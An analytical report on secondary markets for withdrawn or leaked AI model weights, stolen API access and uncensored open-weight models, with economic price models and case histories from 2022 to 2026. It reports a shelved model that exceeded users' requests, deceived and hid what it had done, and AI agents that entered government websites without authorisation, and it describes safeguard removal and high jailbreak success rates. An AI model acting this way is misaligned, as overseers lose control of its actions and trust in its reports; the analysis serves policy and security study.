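# Secondary markets for withdrawn or leaked AI models and how they might be disrupted

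## What is withdrawn, what leaks and what can be sold

A secondary market for AI models is any exchange, paid or free, in which someone other than the developer supplies a model or access to it. Such an exchange can begin after a withdrawal, when a developer or platform decides to stop offering a model, or after a leak, when weights, code or access spread by accident or theft beyond the people the developer allowed to have them. In either case, people may want a model that the developer will not supply to them but someone else may be able to.

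Whether someone else can run a model depends mostly on who has its weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, stored in a file or, for a big model, a set of files. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and repeatedly combines them with the weights, producing the answer one word or piece of a word at a time. This doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has the file and the fairly short program that puts the weights in their places can run the model on their own machines, possibly without the developer ever knowing.

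Developers guard this file to very different degrees, and Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, give examples from the models of their day. DeepMind kept its Chinchilla model entirely private. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were hosted models: they ran on servers that the developer or a partner controlled, and customers reached them through an account. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for download, which makes Llama 2 an open-weight model. (Seger and colleagues write "open-source" for this, and say that they use the word loosely.)

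The company behind a hosted model can filter requests, enforce its rules and close accounts. Seger and colleagues argue that once weights are public, users can get around any safeguard the developer built in, and those with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) without oversight. In 2023 they knew of no method that reliably prevented this.

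### Three kinds of withdrawal, and who keeps a copy

A developer can shelve a model before release, switch off a hosted model that people already use, or delete an open-weight model from its official page. The remaining copies are in very different places in each case.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had come out that same month. The new version was more persistent in finishing tasks, which OpenAI wanted, but it also went beyond what users had asked for without checking back, and it was more prone to deception. It also did not tell people about things it had done or left undone, according to Kobie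 (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when it hits an obstacle. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and got into government websites without authorisation.

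Beaumont (2026) called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, while Ray and Kobie wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. The distinction makes little difference to what happens to the weights. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model (the large network that later training turns into a finished product) for future versions of GPT-6, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted that month in *AI #195*. So a shelved model can stay on its developer's servers, and staff can keep working with it. None of the four reports mentions a copy of GPT-6.1 Astra anywhere else.

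A buyer could get the weights of such a model only through an insider or a break-in. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it protects Astra and similar models inside the company with stricter isolation and by encrypting checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Jackson accuses OpenAI of "repeated failure" to secure its models internally, but the incidents behind the charge involved agents getting into other organisations' systems, not outsiders taking weights from OpenAI's.

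Shelving can also be partial or temporary. Kobie compares Astra with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company offered only to approved organisations, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous. OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights nine months later. The organisations approved for Mythos got access to a hosted model, so more people had logins they could lose or lend, but they did not have the model file.

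When a company switches off a hosted model, its users keep any work they saved but have no copy of the model. The developer normally keeps the weights and can restore access. OpenAI did so in 2025, after its removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT disappointed many users. Those users wanted the model but had no copies to trade. VentureBeat cites the episode as a warning to businesses that build on models they do not hold. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was also a withdrawal of hosted models.

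Deleting an open-weight model from its official page does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Seger and colleagues call this kind of release irreversible. The developer cannot stop anyone from using the old copy or make them install a corrected one. Users who like the flaw because it lets them do something harmful have a strong incentive to refuse the correction. After a deletion, the developer still has a copy, and so may every past downloader, the websites that keep duplicates and the companies that run the model for paying customers. Many of these holders, unlike people who pass on stolen weights, also have firm legal rights to the model, because some common open licences are irrevocable.

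A case from autumn 2025 falls between the last two kinds. US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had defamed her by making up news stories about her. On 31 October Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website meant for developers, because non-developers had been using it there to ask factual questions. VentureBeat reported that Gemma remained available through Google's API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Google also publishes the Gemma weights, so copies people had already downloaded would have kept working. Blackburn demanded that companies "shut [models] down until you can control it". A company can do that with a model that runs only on its own servers, but Google could only stop offering Gemma through its own services.

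### The goods, and what a buyer needs to use them

Weights are the most complete thing a buyer can get, and for the largest models they are also the hardest to use. The obstacle is memory. As a rough rule, a computer needs

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

and some more on top, which grows with the length of the conversation and the number of people using the model at once. The smallest Gemma has 270 million weights. At 16 bits each, a common precision, that comes to about half a gigabyte, and a phone can hold it. A model with a trillion weights, roughly the size of Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, needs 2,000 gigabytes at the same precision. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the buyer would need 25 of them before the model had produced a word.

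Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the trillion-weight model to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, and a single server with eight H100s can then hold it with memory to spare. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A buyer can rent one by the hour instead, but must then become a cloud company's customer. A buyer willing to wait much longer for each answer can also keep the weights in ordinary computer memory. OpenAI has not published the size of Astra, so outsiders cannot work out what a stolen copy would require. The thief of a private model would also need the program that runs it, or someone able to reconstruct that program, whereas software for running the popular open-weight models is free.

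Altered copies are the next kind of good. The best known are uncensored models, which are open-weight models that someone has changed to stop them refusing harmful requests. Other people fine-tune a model for a trade or a language, or shrink it to run on a cheaper machine. The buyer needs no more hardware than the original requires and can skip the skilled work of altering it. Since the original was free to download, the seller is charging for that work, and can be undercut by anyone who does the same work and gives the result away.

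Stolen accounts and keys are the easiest goods for a buyer to use. A key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to a hosted model. Someone with a stolen key can use the most capable public models from an old laptop, because the developer's servers do the computing, and the real customer gets the bill. Security firms often call the takeover of such access LLMjacking. Unlike with stolen weights, the developer's filters still apply, the developer can see the requests, and the key stops working once the customer or the developer cancels it. Stolen access can let someone use a model they are not authorised to use, such as one reserved for approved organisations, but not a model that the developer has switched off.

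A developer's training code, internal documents, training data and customer details can also be sold, often to quite different buyers. A rival developer could learn from training code, but it would need engineers who understand the code and, to build a model of the same size, a great deal of computing power. Any fraudster can use customer details without special hardware. Sometimes the most likely buyer is the company that lost the files, which may pay to keep them from spreading. Reports of a "leak" at an AI company often concern files of this kind, and they don't show that a model has escaped unless its weights were among the files.

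### Why people compare models with exploits

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a device or program. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, or an exploit for such a flaw. Exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them to governments or other customers, and some publish the prices they will pay. The trade in model weights is fairly similar. In both trades, the product is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, the seller can sell it twice, and a buyer who inspects it thoroughly before paying has more or less received it. The exploit trade is much older, and price lists, leaked correspondence and prosecutions have left a record that the trade in AI models does not yet have. The two products have recently begun to overlap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected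 systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone who would buy zero-days might well pay for a model that finds them.

The comparison with exploits is weakest on how the goods lose their value. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch, and the exploit stops working on every device whose owner installs it. A copy of a model can be patched only if the person holding it wants the patch. The model's price falls instead when a better one, perhaps a free one, becomes available, and that happens on a different timetable.

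### Grades of evidence about prices

Prices for models, accounts and exploits come from sources of very unequal worth. Four grades cover nearly all of them, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A seller's asking price. Anyone can post one. It shows that somebody hopes for money, and it doesn't even show that they have the goods.
2. A buyer's published offer, such as a broker's price list. A firm has put its name to a figure, which is something, but the figure is often a maximum with conditions attached, and a high one is good advertising.
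3. A reported sale. A journalist, a researcher or one of the parties says that money changed hands. How much this is worth depends on how they know and what they gain by saying so.
4. A payment proved in court, through bank records, messages or a guilty plea. This is the best evidence of who paid whom and how much, although it covers only people who got caught, and it tends to arrive years late.

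An asking price of a million dollars and a proven payment of ten thousand measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

Free copying is easier to trace than selling. Public hosting sites list their files and often count downloads, while a private sale may leave no public trace unless someone talks or the police step in. The lack of proven sales is therefore only weak evidence that no paid market exists, but it is still some evidence, because sellers have to find buyers and most sellers advertise somewhere that researchers can look.

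The public will probably never see a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra unless someone steals it. Free copies of a deleted open-weight model will probably keep circulating, so a seller would have to offer something they lack. Both are guesses based on where the files are held, and they need checking against whether models that developers withdrew have moved to a paid market, spread for free or disappeared.

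## Economic theory of selling something that can be copied

Unlike a car seller, someone who sells a file of model weights still has a copy after the sale, and so does the buyer. If the weights are stolen, neither can take the other to court. Both facts make a stolen model surprisingly hard to sell, even when the thief has the genuine weights and somebody wants them.

### Why stolen weights are hard to sell

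Someone who sells model weights keeps a copy and can sell it again. Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* describes the same problem in the chat rooms where criminals traded stolen card numbers and bank logins in the 2000s. A login to an account holding $2,000 is worth up to $2,000 to whoever empties the account first and nothing to the next person, but the seller can sell it ten times and no buyer can tell. A buyer could change the password to shut the others out, but the bank would then email the account's owner. Weights have no password, so a buyer of weights can't shut others out this way.

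How much this matters depends on what the buyer wants. Someone who needs help writing code loses nothing if a stranger has the same model. A rival company that buys the model to get ahead of its competitors loses most of what it paid for, and so does someone who hopes to find software flaws before anyone else.

The next obstacle is that buyers can't easily inspect a model before paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem, known as the information paradox, in a 1962 essay on invention: buyers can't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it without paying. The paradox is a little weaker for models than for secrets, because a seller can let the buyer put questions to the model without handing over the file. But the seller might be passing the questions to someone else's hosted model, and even an honest demonstration doesn't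 prove that the file delivered later will contain the same model. Lawful trade has the same difficulty. Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2023), who design a legal market for weights in *Train 'n Trade*, note that buyers can judge a dataset fairly easily from basic statistics but can judge the value of weights only after testing them.

When buyers can't judge quality, bad goods can drive out good ones. George Akerlof argued this in his 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, and Herley and Florêncio give a short version. Suppose the values sellers place on their goods are evenly spread from $0 to $1,000, and buyers would pay 50% more for any item than it is worth to its seller. If everyone could see the quality, everything would sell. But if buyers can't see it and the price is $800, only sellers who value their goods at less than $800 will sell. The average item on offer is then worth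 $400 to its seller and $600 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay $800. If the price falls to $600, the better goods leave the market, the average drops, and buyers will pay only $450. Buyers will pay at most three quarters of any asking price, so nothing sells.

In the criminal version, many sellers are what traders called rippers, who take the money and deliver junk or nothing. Herley and Florêncio cite a count of card numbers posted on one channel, in which 22% failed the arithmetic check that all valid card numbers pass. They also estimate what they call the ripper tax. Suppose a card number sells for $3.50, a real one yields $35 of fraud, and buyers insist on doubling their money. These figures imply that four in five of the cards on offer are fake. Of the $3,500 that buyers spend on a thousand cards, thieves with real cards get $700 and rippers get $2,800. These are round numbers chosen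 to illustrate the mechanism. Nobody could measure the real rate, because none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale.

The lemons argument applies only imperfectly to AI models. A seller can easily fake a screenshot of a bank balance, but would struggle to fake good answers to hard new questions without a model that is about as good. A careful buyer can therefore learn quite a lot about a model's quality, but not whether the seller will deliver, how many others have the file, or whether someone has tampered with it. Herley and Florêncio describe phishing kits (ready-made packages for stealing passwords) with hidden code that sent everything the buyer stole back to the kit's author. A thief could hide something similar in the program that runs a model. Less careful buyers do get fooled, as the trade in fake hacking chatbots suggests.

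Each buyer can become a competing seller. Say ten people would each pay $100,000 for a model. The first to buy it can offer copies to the other nine at $90,000, and the second can undercut the first. Since a copy costs nothing to make, nothing obvious stops the price from falling to zero, and a single free upload would end sales for everyone. Buyers who expect the price to fall will wait. The seller does best by charging the first buyer as much as possible, or by finding a buyer with their own reasons to keep the file private.

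### Escrow, samples, reputation and renting

Some of the remedies markets have developed for distrust would help here. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, which stops the seller from taking the payment without delivering. Escrow doesn't settle disputes over the file's quality, because a buyer who complains already has the file and can keep it.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by having a broker do the testing. Both traders send their weights to the broker, who combines them, measures on its own test data whether the buyer's model would improve, and tells the buyer privately. The broker helps settle a price and passes on the weights only if the buyer wants to go ahead. In one experiment with small image-recognition models, two traders who used the market ended up with models about 10 and 16 percentage points more accurate than if they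 had trained alone. The design depends entirely on the broker being honest, and a broker in stolen weights would have a complete copy of them and no particular reason not to sell it.

Samples are safe to hand out but prove little. A few sample answers could have come from another model, and a fragment of the file is just a long list of numbers. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Revocable Backdoor for Deep Model Trading*, propose a full trial version instead. They start from buyers' right under US commercial law to return goods that don't match the contract, which makes little sense for a model because the buyer can keep a copy.

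Under their scheme, the buyer pays a deposit and gets a model with a hidden backdoor that makes it give wrong answers when a certain trigger pattern appears in an image. If the buyer then pays the rest, the seller sends a set of numbers that switches the backdoor off. If the buyer keeps the trial version without paying, the seller publishes the trigger. Xu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, where the threat has some force. A company that uses the model for face recognition at its front door can't stop strangers from showing it the pattern. But someone who runs a stolen language model in private controls all its input, so publishing the trigger would hardly matter. The scheme's other sanction is a lawsuit, which a thief can't bring. Buyers of stolen weights would also have to worry about backdoors that the seller never intended to switch off.

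Reputation works best where people trade often and keep the same names. In the chat rooms that Herley and Florêncio describe, a trader caught cheating could return under a new nickname, and an honest sale improved the seller's reputation only with that buyer. Cheats also gained by slandering honest sellers. The traders who did well formed lasting partnerships and avoided the open market, which left it to newcomers, cheats and people with goods they couldn't turn into money themselves. A person who has stolen one model would struggle to join such a partnership because they may only ever have one thing to sell, which leaves them with no record to point to and little future business to lose.

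Renting does more than any of these. The seller keeps the weights on a server and charges for use, as the developers of hosted models do. A customer can try the model for a few dollars and leave as soon as the answers get worse, so a dishonest seller earns one small payment instead of the whole price. Customers never receive the file, so they can't resell it, although they could share their login or train another model on the answers. They also don't need an expensive server of their own, and most won't care how many other customers there are.

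A thief who hosts a stolen model and rents out access also keeps control of it, and can cut off a customer who stops paying, much as a developer can close an account.

But renting out a model gives investigators more to look for than selling the file does. A file changes hands once, while a rental business needs powerful computers, a steady flow of payments and a way for customers to find it. The host can also read customers' requests, which will put off anyone with serious secrets. Selling stolen access to a legitimate hosted model avoids the cost of the computers, which is one reason to expect more trade in stolen accounts than in stolen weights.

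### A ceiling on the price

A simple formula puts most of these considerations together. The most that a sensible buyer would pay for a file is

willingness to pay = q(V − S) − C

where q is the chance that the file is genuine, V is its value to the buyer, S is the value of the best free substitute, and C is the added cost and legal risk of dealing with a thief. The reasoning is that a buyer who gets a genuine file has something worth V instead of something worth S, and so gains V − S. A buyer who gets a fake goes back to the free substitute and has gained nothing. C is lost either way.

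With illustrative values of V = $1,000,000, q = 0.3 and C = $20,000, and no free substitute (S = 0), the ceiling is 0.3 × $1,000,000 − $20,000 = $280,000. If a free model is worth $900,000 to the same buyer, the ceiling is 0.3 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $10,000. The ceiling falls by 96% even though the quality of the file and the trustworthiness of the seller haven't changed.

Even if the buyer believed the seller completely (q = 1), the seller could still get no more than $80,000 with S at $900,000. Once the free model is worth more than about $933,000, this buyer should refuse the stolen one even as a gift, because the likely gain no longer covers the risk.

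A seller should also expect to receive less than the ceiling. Sellers don't know what the file is worth to each buyer, so Huang and colleagues use the standard result that the best asking price is the one that maximizes the price times the chance of a sale. If buyers' ceilings are spread evenly between $0 and $280,000, the best asking price is $140,000, and half of the buyers will refuse it.

The formula doesn't account for fakes that carry malicious code or for buyers who dislike risk. Its most important omission is time. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a stolen model is worth $50,000 a month more than the best free one, and that free models will catch up in five months. The advantage is worth $250,000 on the day of the theft, but only $100,000 after three months of finding a buyer, haggling and setting up servers. So a seller needs to know how far behind the free models are.

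### How close the free models are

Researchers usually express the gap between closed and open-weight models as a lag, the time since the best closed model scored what the best open-weight model scores today. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December 2026. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and at 4.4 months on a measure of how long a task a model can complete.

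The gap between open-weight and closed models is a bit larger for hacking, and the hacking figures matter more here because hacking is an obvious reason to want a model its developer won't supply. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

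In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on hacking, but only a six-month-old one overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on hacking for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3 is the nearest thing to a direct test of what a stolen model would have been worth. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its skill at building exploits. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), and then published them.

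Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 in September, and it produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). It succeeded 50 times in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In the same tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Anyone who had paid a large sum in April for a stolen copy of Mythos Preview, just to write these exploits, could have had an almost equal model for free by the autumn.

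Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of tests. Writing exploits for known browser flaws is also only one part of hacking. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A stolen copy of one of those closed models would therefore still have been more useful for long attacks.

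It is less clear whether criminals would pay much for that extra. Blanco reports that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. Attackers may have hidden their tools well or needed more time. Or a strong hacking model may be worth less to criminals than its test scores suggest, in which case V is smaller too.

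Some buyers want a model that never refuses more than they want the most capable one. For them, the free substitute is even closer. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 uncensored models on the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026. GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests after the researchers removed its restrictions.

Free weights still cost money to run, but this doesn't help the thief much. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone renting out a stolen model has to compete with those prices while paying for machines as large as the developer's.

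### Buyers who want a lead

The argument so far assumes a buyer who could make do with a free model. A state or a rival developer may want capabilities that the free models lack, and would have strong reasons not to resell the model. The formula can also be applied to such a buyer. If a model is worth $100 million more to a government than any free model, the chance that the file is genuine is one half and the added cost is $5 million, the government would pay at most $45 million. These numbers are also invented, but economic theory does not rule them out.

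Several of the obstacles are also smaller for a government. It has engineers who can test a model properly, machines to run it on, and no fear of prosecution at home. It would keep the file secret for its own sake, so it would not become a competing seller. The lag of three to seven months is an average over tests that many models can take. The lead could be longer on a skill that only one unreleased model has, and a few months might be enough for an intelligence service that wanted to get into a particular set of networks.

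Exclusivity gets harder, though, because a government that pays for a lead over another government has the most to lose from a second sale, and a seller who has found one such customer can probably identify another. Exploit brokers limit a similar risk by paying in instalments, which they can stop if the exploit becomes known. Instalments work less well for weights, because a second government would keep its copy as secret as the first would.

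The seller's position is weaker than the ceiling implies. A state able to use a frontier model may well be able to steal one, in which case it will pay a thief no more than it saves by not stealing the model itself. It can also take the file and refuse to pay, or arrest the seller. A rival developer has fewer ways to coerce a thief but far more to lose. Its engineers would have to know about the purchase, and any of them could report it. For a company worth billions, C might be larger than V.

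A rival can also learn from a hosted model more cheaply by buying ordinary access and training its own model on the answers. That doesn't work for a model nobody outside the company can use, so a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra might be worth more to a competitor than one already on sale. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of shelving its predecessor. A competitor could then learn from the newer model for the price of a subscription, and would have needed stolen weights only for whatever the older model did better.

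So the objection holds for a small number of possible deals but not for the wider market. Nobody outside such a deal knows what a government would pay for weights, and the prices governments pay for exploits are only a rough guide. If these sales happen, they should resemble the upper tier that Herley and Florêncio describe, where the parties already know each other and don't need to advertise. A public listing that offers a secret frontier model to anyone with the money is much more likely to come from a ripper.

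## Where withdrawn and leaked weights went

If every buyer can undercut the seller, weights that reach more than a handful of people should soon be free. Five cases from 2022 to 2026, three leaks and two deletions, fit that prediction. In each case, people shared the files for free on public sites.

### Three leaks and two deletions

NovelAI, which sells subscriptions to a story-writing service, added a paid generator of anime-style images on 3 October 2022. Three days later, someone broke into its code repositories. Within about a day, the image model and the code to run it were circulating as a torrent, a file that people download in pieces from one another's computers. NovelAI told its customers about the break-in and kept selling subscriptions. Hobbyists blended the leaked weights into their own free anime models, so parts of the leaked model continued to circulate under other names.

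Meta's LLaMA leaked without a break-in, as far as anyone knows. Meta announced the language model on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. A torrent of the weights appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March, and any of the approved researchers could have supplied it. Meta sent takedown notices over some of the copies and download tools but kept its application scheme open. About a week after the leak, volunteers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that let most businesses use it. After that, few people had a reason to want the leaked model, let alone pay for it.

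On 28 January 2024 an anonymous account put a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face as a free download. Its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only as a hosted service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral but didn't demand the model's removal. Other users soon expanded the compressed weights to full size, which makes a model easier to train further but can't restore the detail lost in compression.

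Both deletions happened at Microsoft. In mid-April 2024 its researchers published the language model WizardLM 2, then took it down a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" the company's toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive text. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model before the deletion and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Microsoft declined to comment. The re-uploaders had a strong legal basis, since Microsoft had released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell what it covers.

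Several commercial hosts earned money from WizardLM 2 after its deletion by running it for customers who paid by the amount of text. Since the file was free, those customers were paying for computing time and convenience. This kind of rental business would also suit a thief best, but a thief could not run it openly as these hosts did.

The WizardLM researchers had also said they would release a version with 70 billion weights in the following days. They never posted it, and no copy has come to light, so nobody outside Microsoft seems to have it. Anyone can still get the model they did post because it was on a public page for a few hours.

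Microsoft gave less explanation for its second deletion. It released Mage-Flow, a small image generator with four billion weights, on 22 July 2026, according to the project's code page, *Mage*. The model came under the permissive MIT licence, with a notice that it was for research only. Soon afterwards the official Hugging Face pages began returning errors. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* gives no reason for the removal but notes that versions converted by other users were still up.

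M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*, offers one of these copies for free, describes it as unmodified, and promises to take it down if a rights holder objects. The uploader dates the download to around 30 July, about a week after the release, but left a template blank unfilled where the exact version should be. The uploader also supplied a list of checksums, which are fingerprints computed from the contents of each file. Because the list comes from the uploader, it can show only that a download arrived intact. Confirming that the files are really Microsoft's would require checksums that Microsoft published or that an independent person recorded before the deletion.

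### Civitai's banned models of real people

In 2025, users organised to save thousands of models that they knew would be removed from Civitai, a site for sharing models that generate images. Many of the site's files are small add-ons that teach a larger model to draw one particular person, usually a female celebrity or lesser-known internet personality. People had used these add-ons to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Payment processors didn't want to be associated with that material and pressed Civitai to change its rules. In May, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people.

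Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before the removals. Other users had begun an archive on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when the site first signalled a change, and they sped up after the announcement. Hundreds of people joined, and some shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes this effort and mentions no charge for the copies.

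The archivists seem to have tried to hide what they were storing. On Hugging Face the files had names such as "LORA" (the technical term for this kind of add-on) or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name found nothing. Anyone who wanted a particular model had to use a separate lookup site. The site accepted the model's old name, old Civitai address or fingerprint, and returned sample pictures and links to one or more copies.

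The lookup site also let 404 Media count the copies. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had collected data from Civitai to study what people shared there. They found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the rule change, and they gave 404 Media a spreadsheet with each model's name, former address and fingerprint. 404 Media put these entries into the lookup site, followed the links, and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face.

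About one in ten of the models known to have been deleted had a copy that a reporter could find within months. The true share is probably higher. The method misses any model that Wagner and Cetinic hadn't recorded, any copy that nobody entered in the lookup site, and everything on other websites or private disks. It also can't show how many people downloaded the copies or what they made with them.

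Hugging Face didn't reply to 404 Media's questions. Its rules prohibit sexual content "created without explicit consent" but don't expressly prohibit a model that can draw a real person. Such a model can also produce satire of a politician, and two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin.

The payment companies had power over Civitai, which needed them to collect money, but not over volunteers who charged nothing. Their pressure removed the models from the site best known for them and made them harder to find, which may well have reduced their use. It also moved at least 5,000 of them to a site where the pages no longer showed what the files were for.

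### How uncensored models outlast removals

Most uncensored models are still on Hugging Face, where their makers posted them, because the company rarely removes them. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models there carried tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". In early October, the company took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking capabilities. The person who made the altered version had advertised it for "offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same person still offered another altered GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted some conditions, and that other accounts advertised models for attacks in similar language.

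Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that merely never refuses requests isn't obviously designed for any of these, which could explain why the company leaves most such models up. It doesn't explain why one model advertised for attacks was removed while others stayed up, and the company didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked.

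Removing one page often leaves the model available elsewhere. Usually, a producer posts an altered model at full size, and other people compress it into formats that run on a home computer and post those under their own accounts. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, tried to map this whole chain on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for each original.

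The number of compressed versions per original varies widely around that average. Other people made about 1,800 compressed versions of one producer's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, and many could have had none. Popular models are therefore much more likely to survive deletion than the average suggests, and obscure ones are less likely to.

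Production is spread over more than a thousand accounts, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. One of the three later disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, including 936 compressed versions of uncensored models. 10a Labs reports that copies of the models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of the 936 can still be found. Replacing them would have been quite easy, since anyone can compress an original again while it is still online.

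The original uncensored version has also become easy to replace. Removing a model's refusals used to take some knowledge of how it works internally. A free program released in late 2025 reduced the job to one command, and by early 2026 it accounted for more than half of new uncensored originals. Producers posted about 89 originals a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. As long as the underlying open-weight model is still available, someone who loses an uncensored version can download another or make their own. Sellers can therefore charge for very little besides running the model, which is the service that paid chatbots built on open models offer.

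Other researchers reached quite different totals. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 altered models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 in August 2025. These totals and the July 2026 figure of 6,500 cover different things, so they don't show a decline. The July figure covers models whose makers chose certain tags. 10a Labs searched for 55 telltale words and had an AI model sort the results, and no person checked how often the model was wrong.

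Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored, and with datasets with and without harmful content. They then mapped which models people had built from which others, and with what training data, and used the map to infer which of the remaining models lacked safeguards. This method can find uncensored models even when their names don't identify them as such. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 models the method had identified, and all were uncensored, so the true error rate among such models is probably below 4%. The test didn't measure how many uncensored models the method missed.

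Their definition is also broader, because it includes models that never had safeguards to remove. One of these is Mistral's own first release, which accounts for their most striking figure, 19 million downloads. Most people who downloaded it probably wanted a good small model to build on and gave little thought to whether it would refuse anything.

Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified, which would be about 3,800, had also spread to at least one of five other hosting platforms. Anyone who wanted every copy of such a model removed would have to persuade several companies, perhaps in several countries.

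### Torrent archives built to outlast removals

In 2026 some users began building archives that don't depend on any hosting company. They use BitTorrent, which lets people download files from one another. Someone who has the complete file and keeps offering it to others is called a seeder. A server called a tracker helps downloaders and seeders find one another but never holds the file. A lost tracker can be replaced, but nobody can get the file once the last seeder leaves, because the torrent contains only checksums for verifying it.

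One members-only archive encourages members to preserve the rarest models by giving them four times the basic credit for seeding if theirs is the only copy. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, reviewed the archive's public catalogue as of 30 November. It listed 33 items, totalling about 936 gigabytes. Of the 33, 23 were uncensored models and 30 belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family.

Park compared the catalogue's fingerprints with the originals on Hugging Face, and every one matched. On 1 December, all the originals were still online and could be accessed without filling in a form. The archive was therefore a backup in case models were removed, and nothing in its public catalogue had been removed yet. Park did not check whether members were actually sharing the files.

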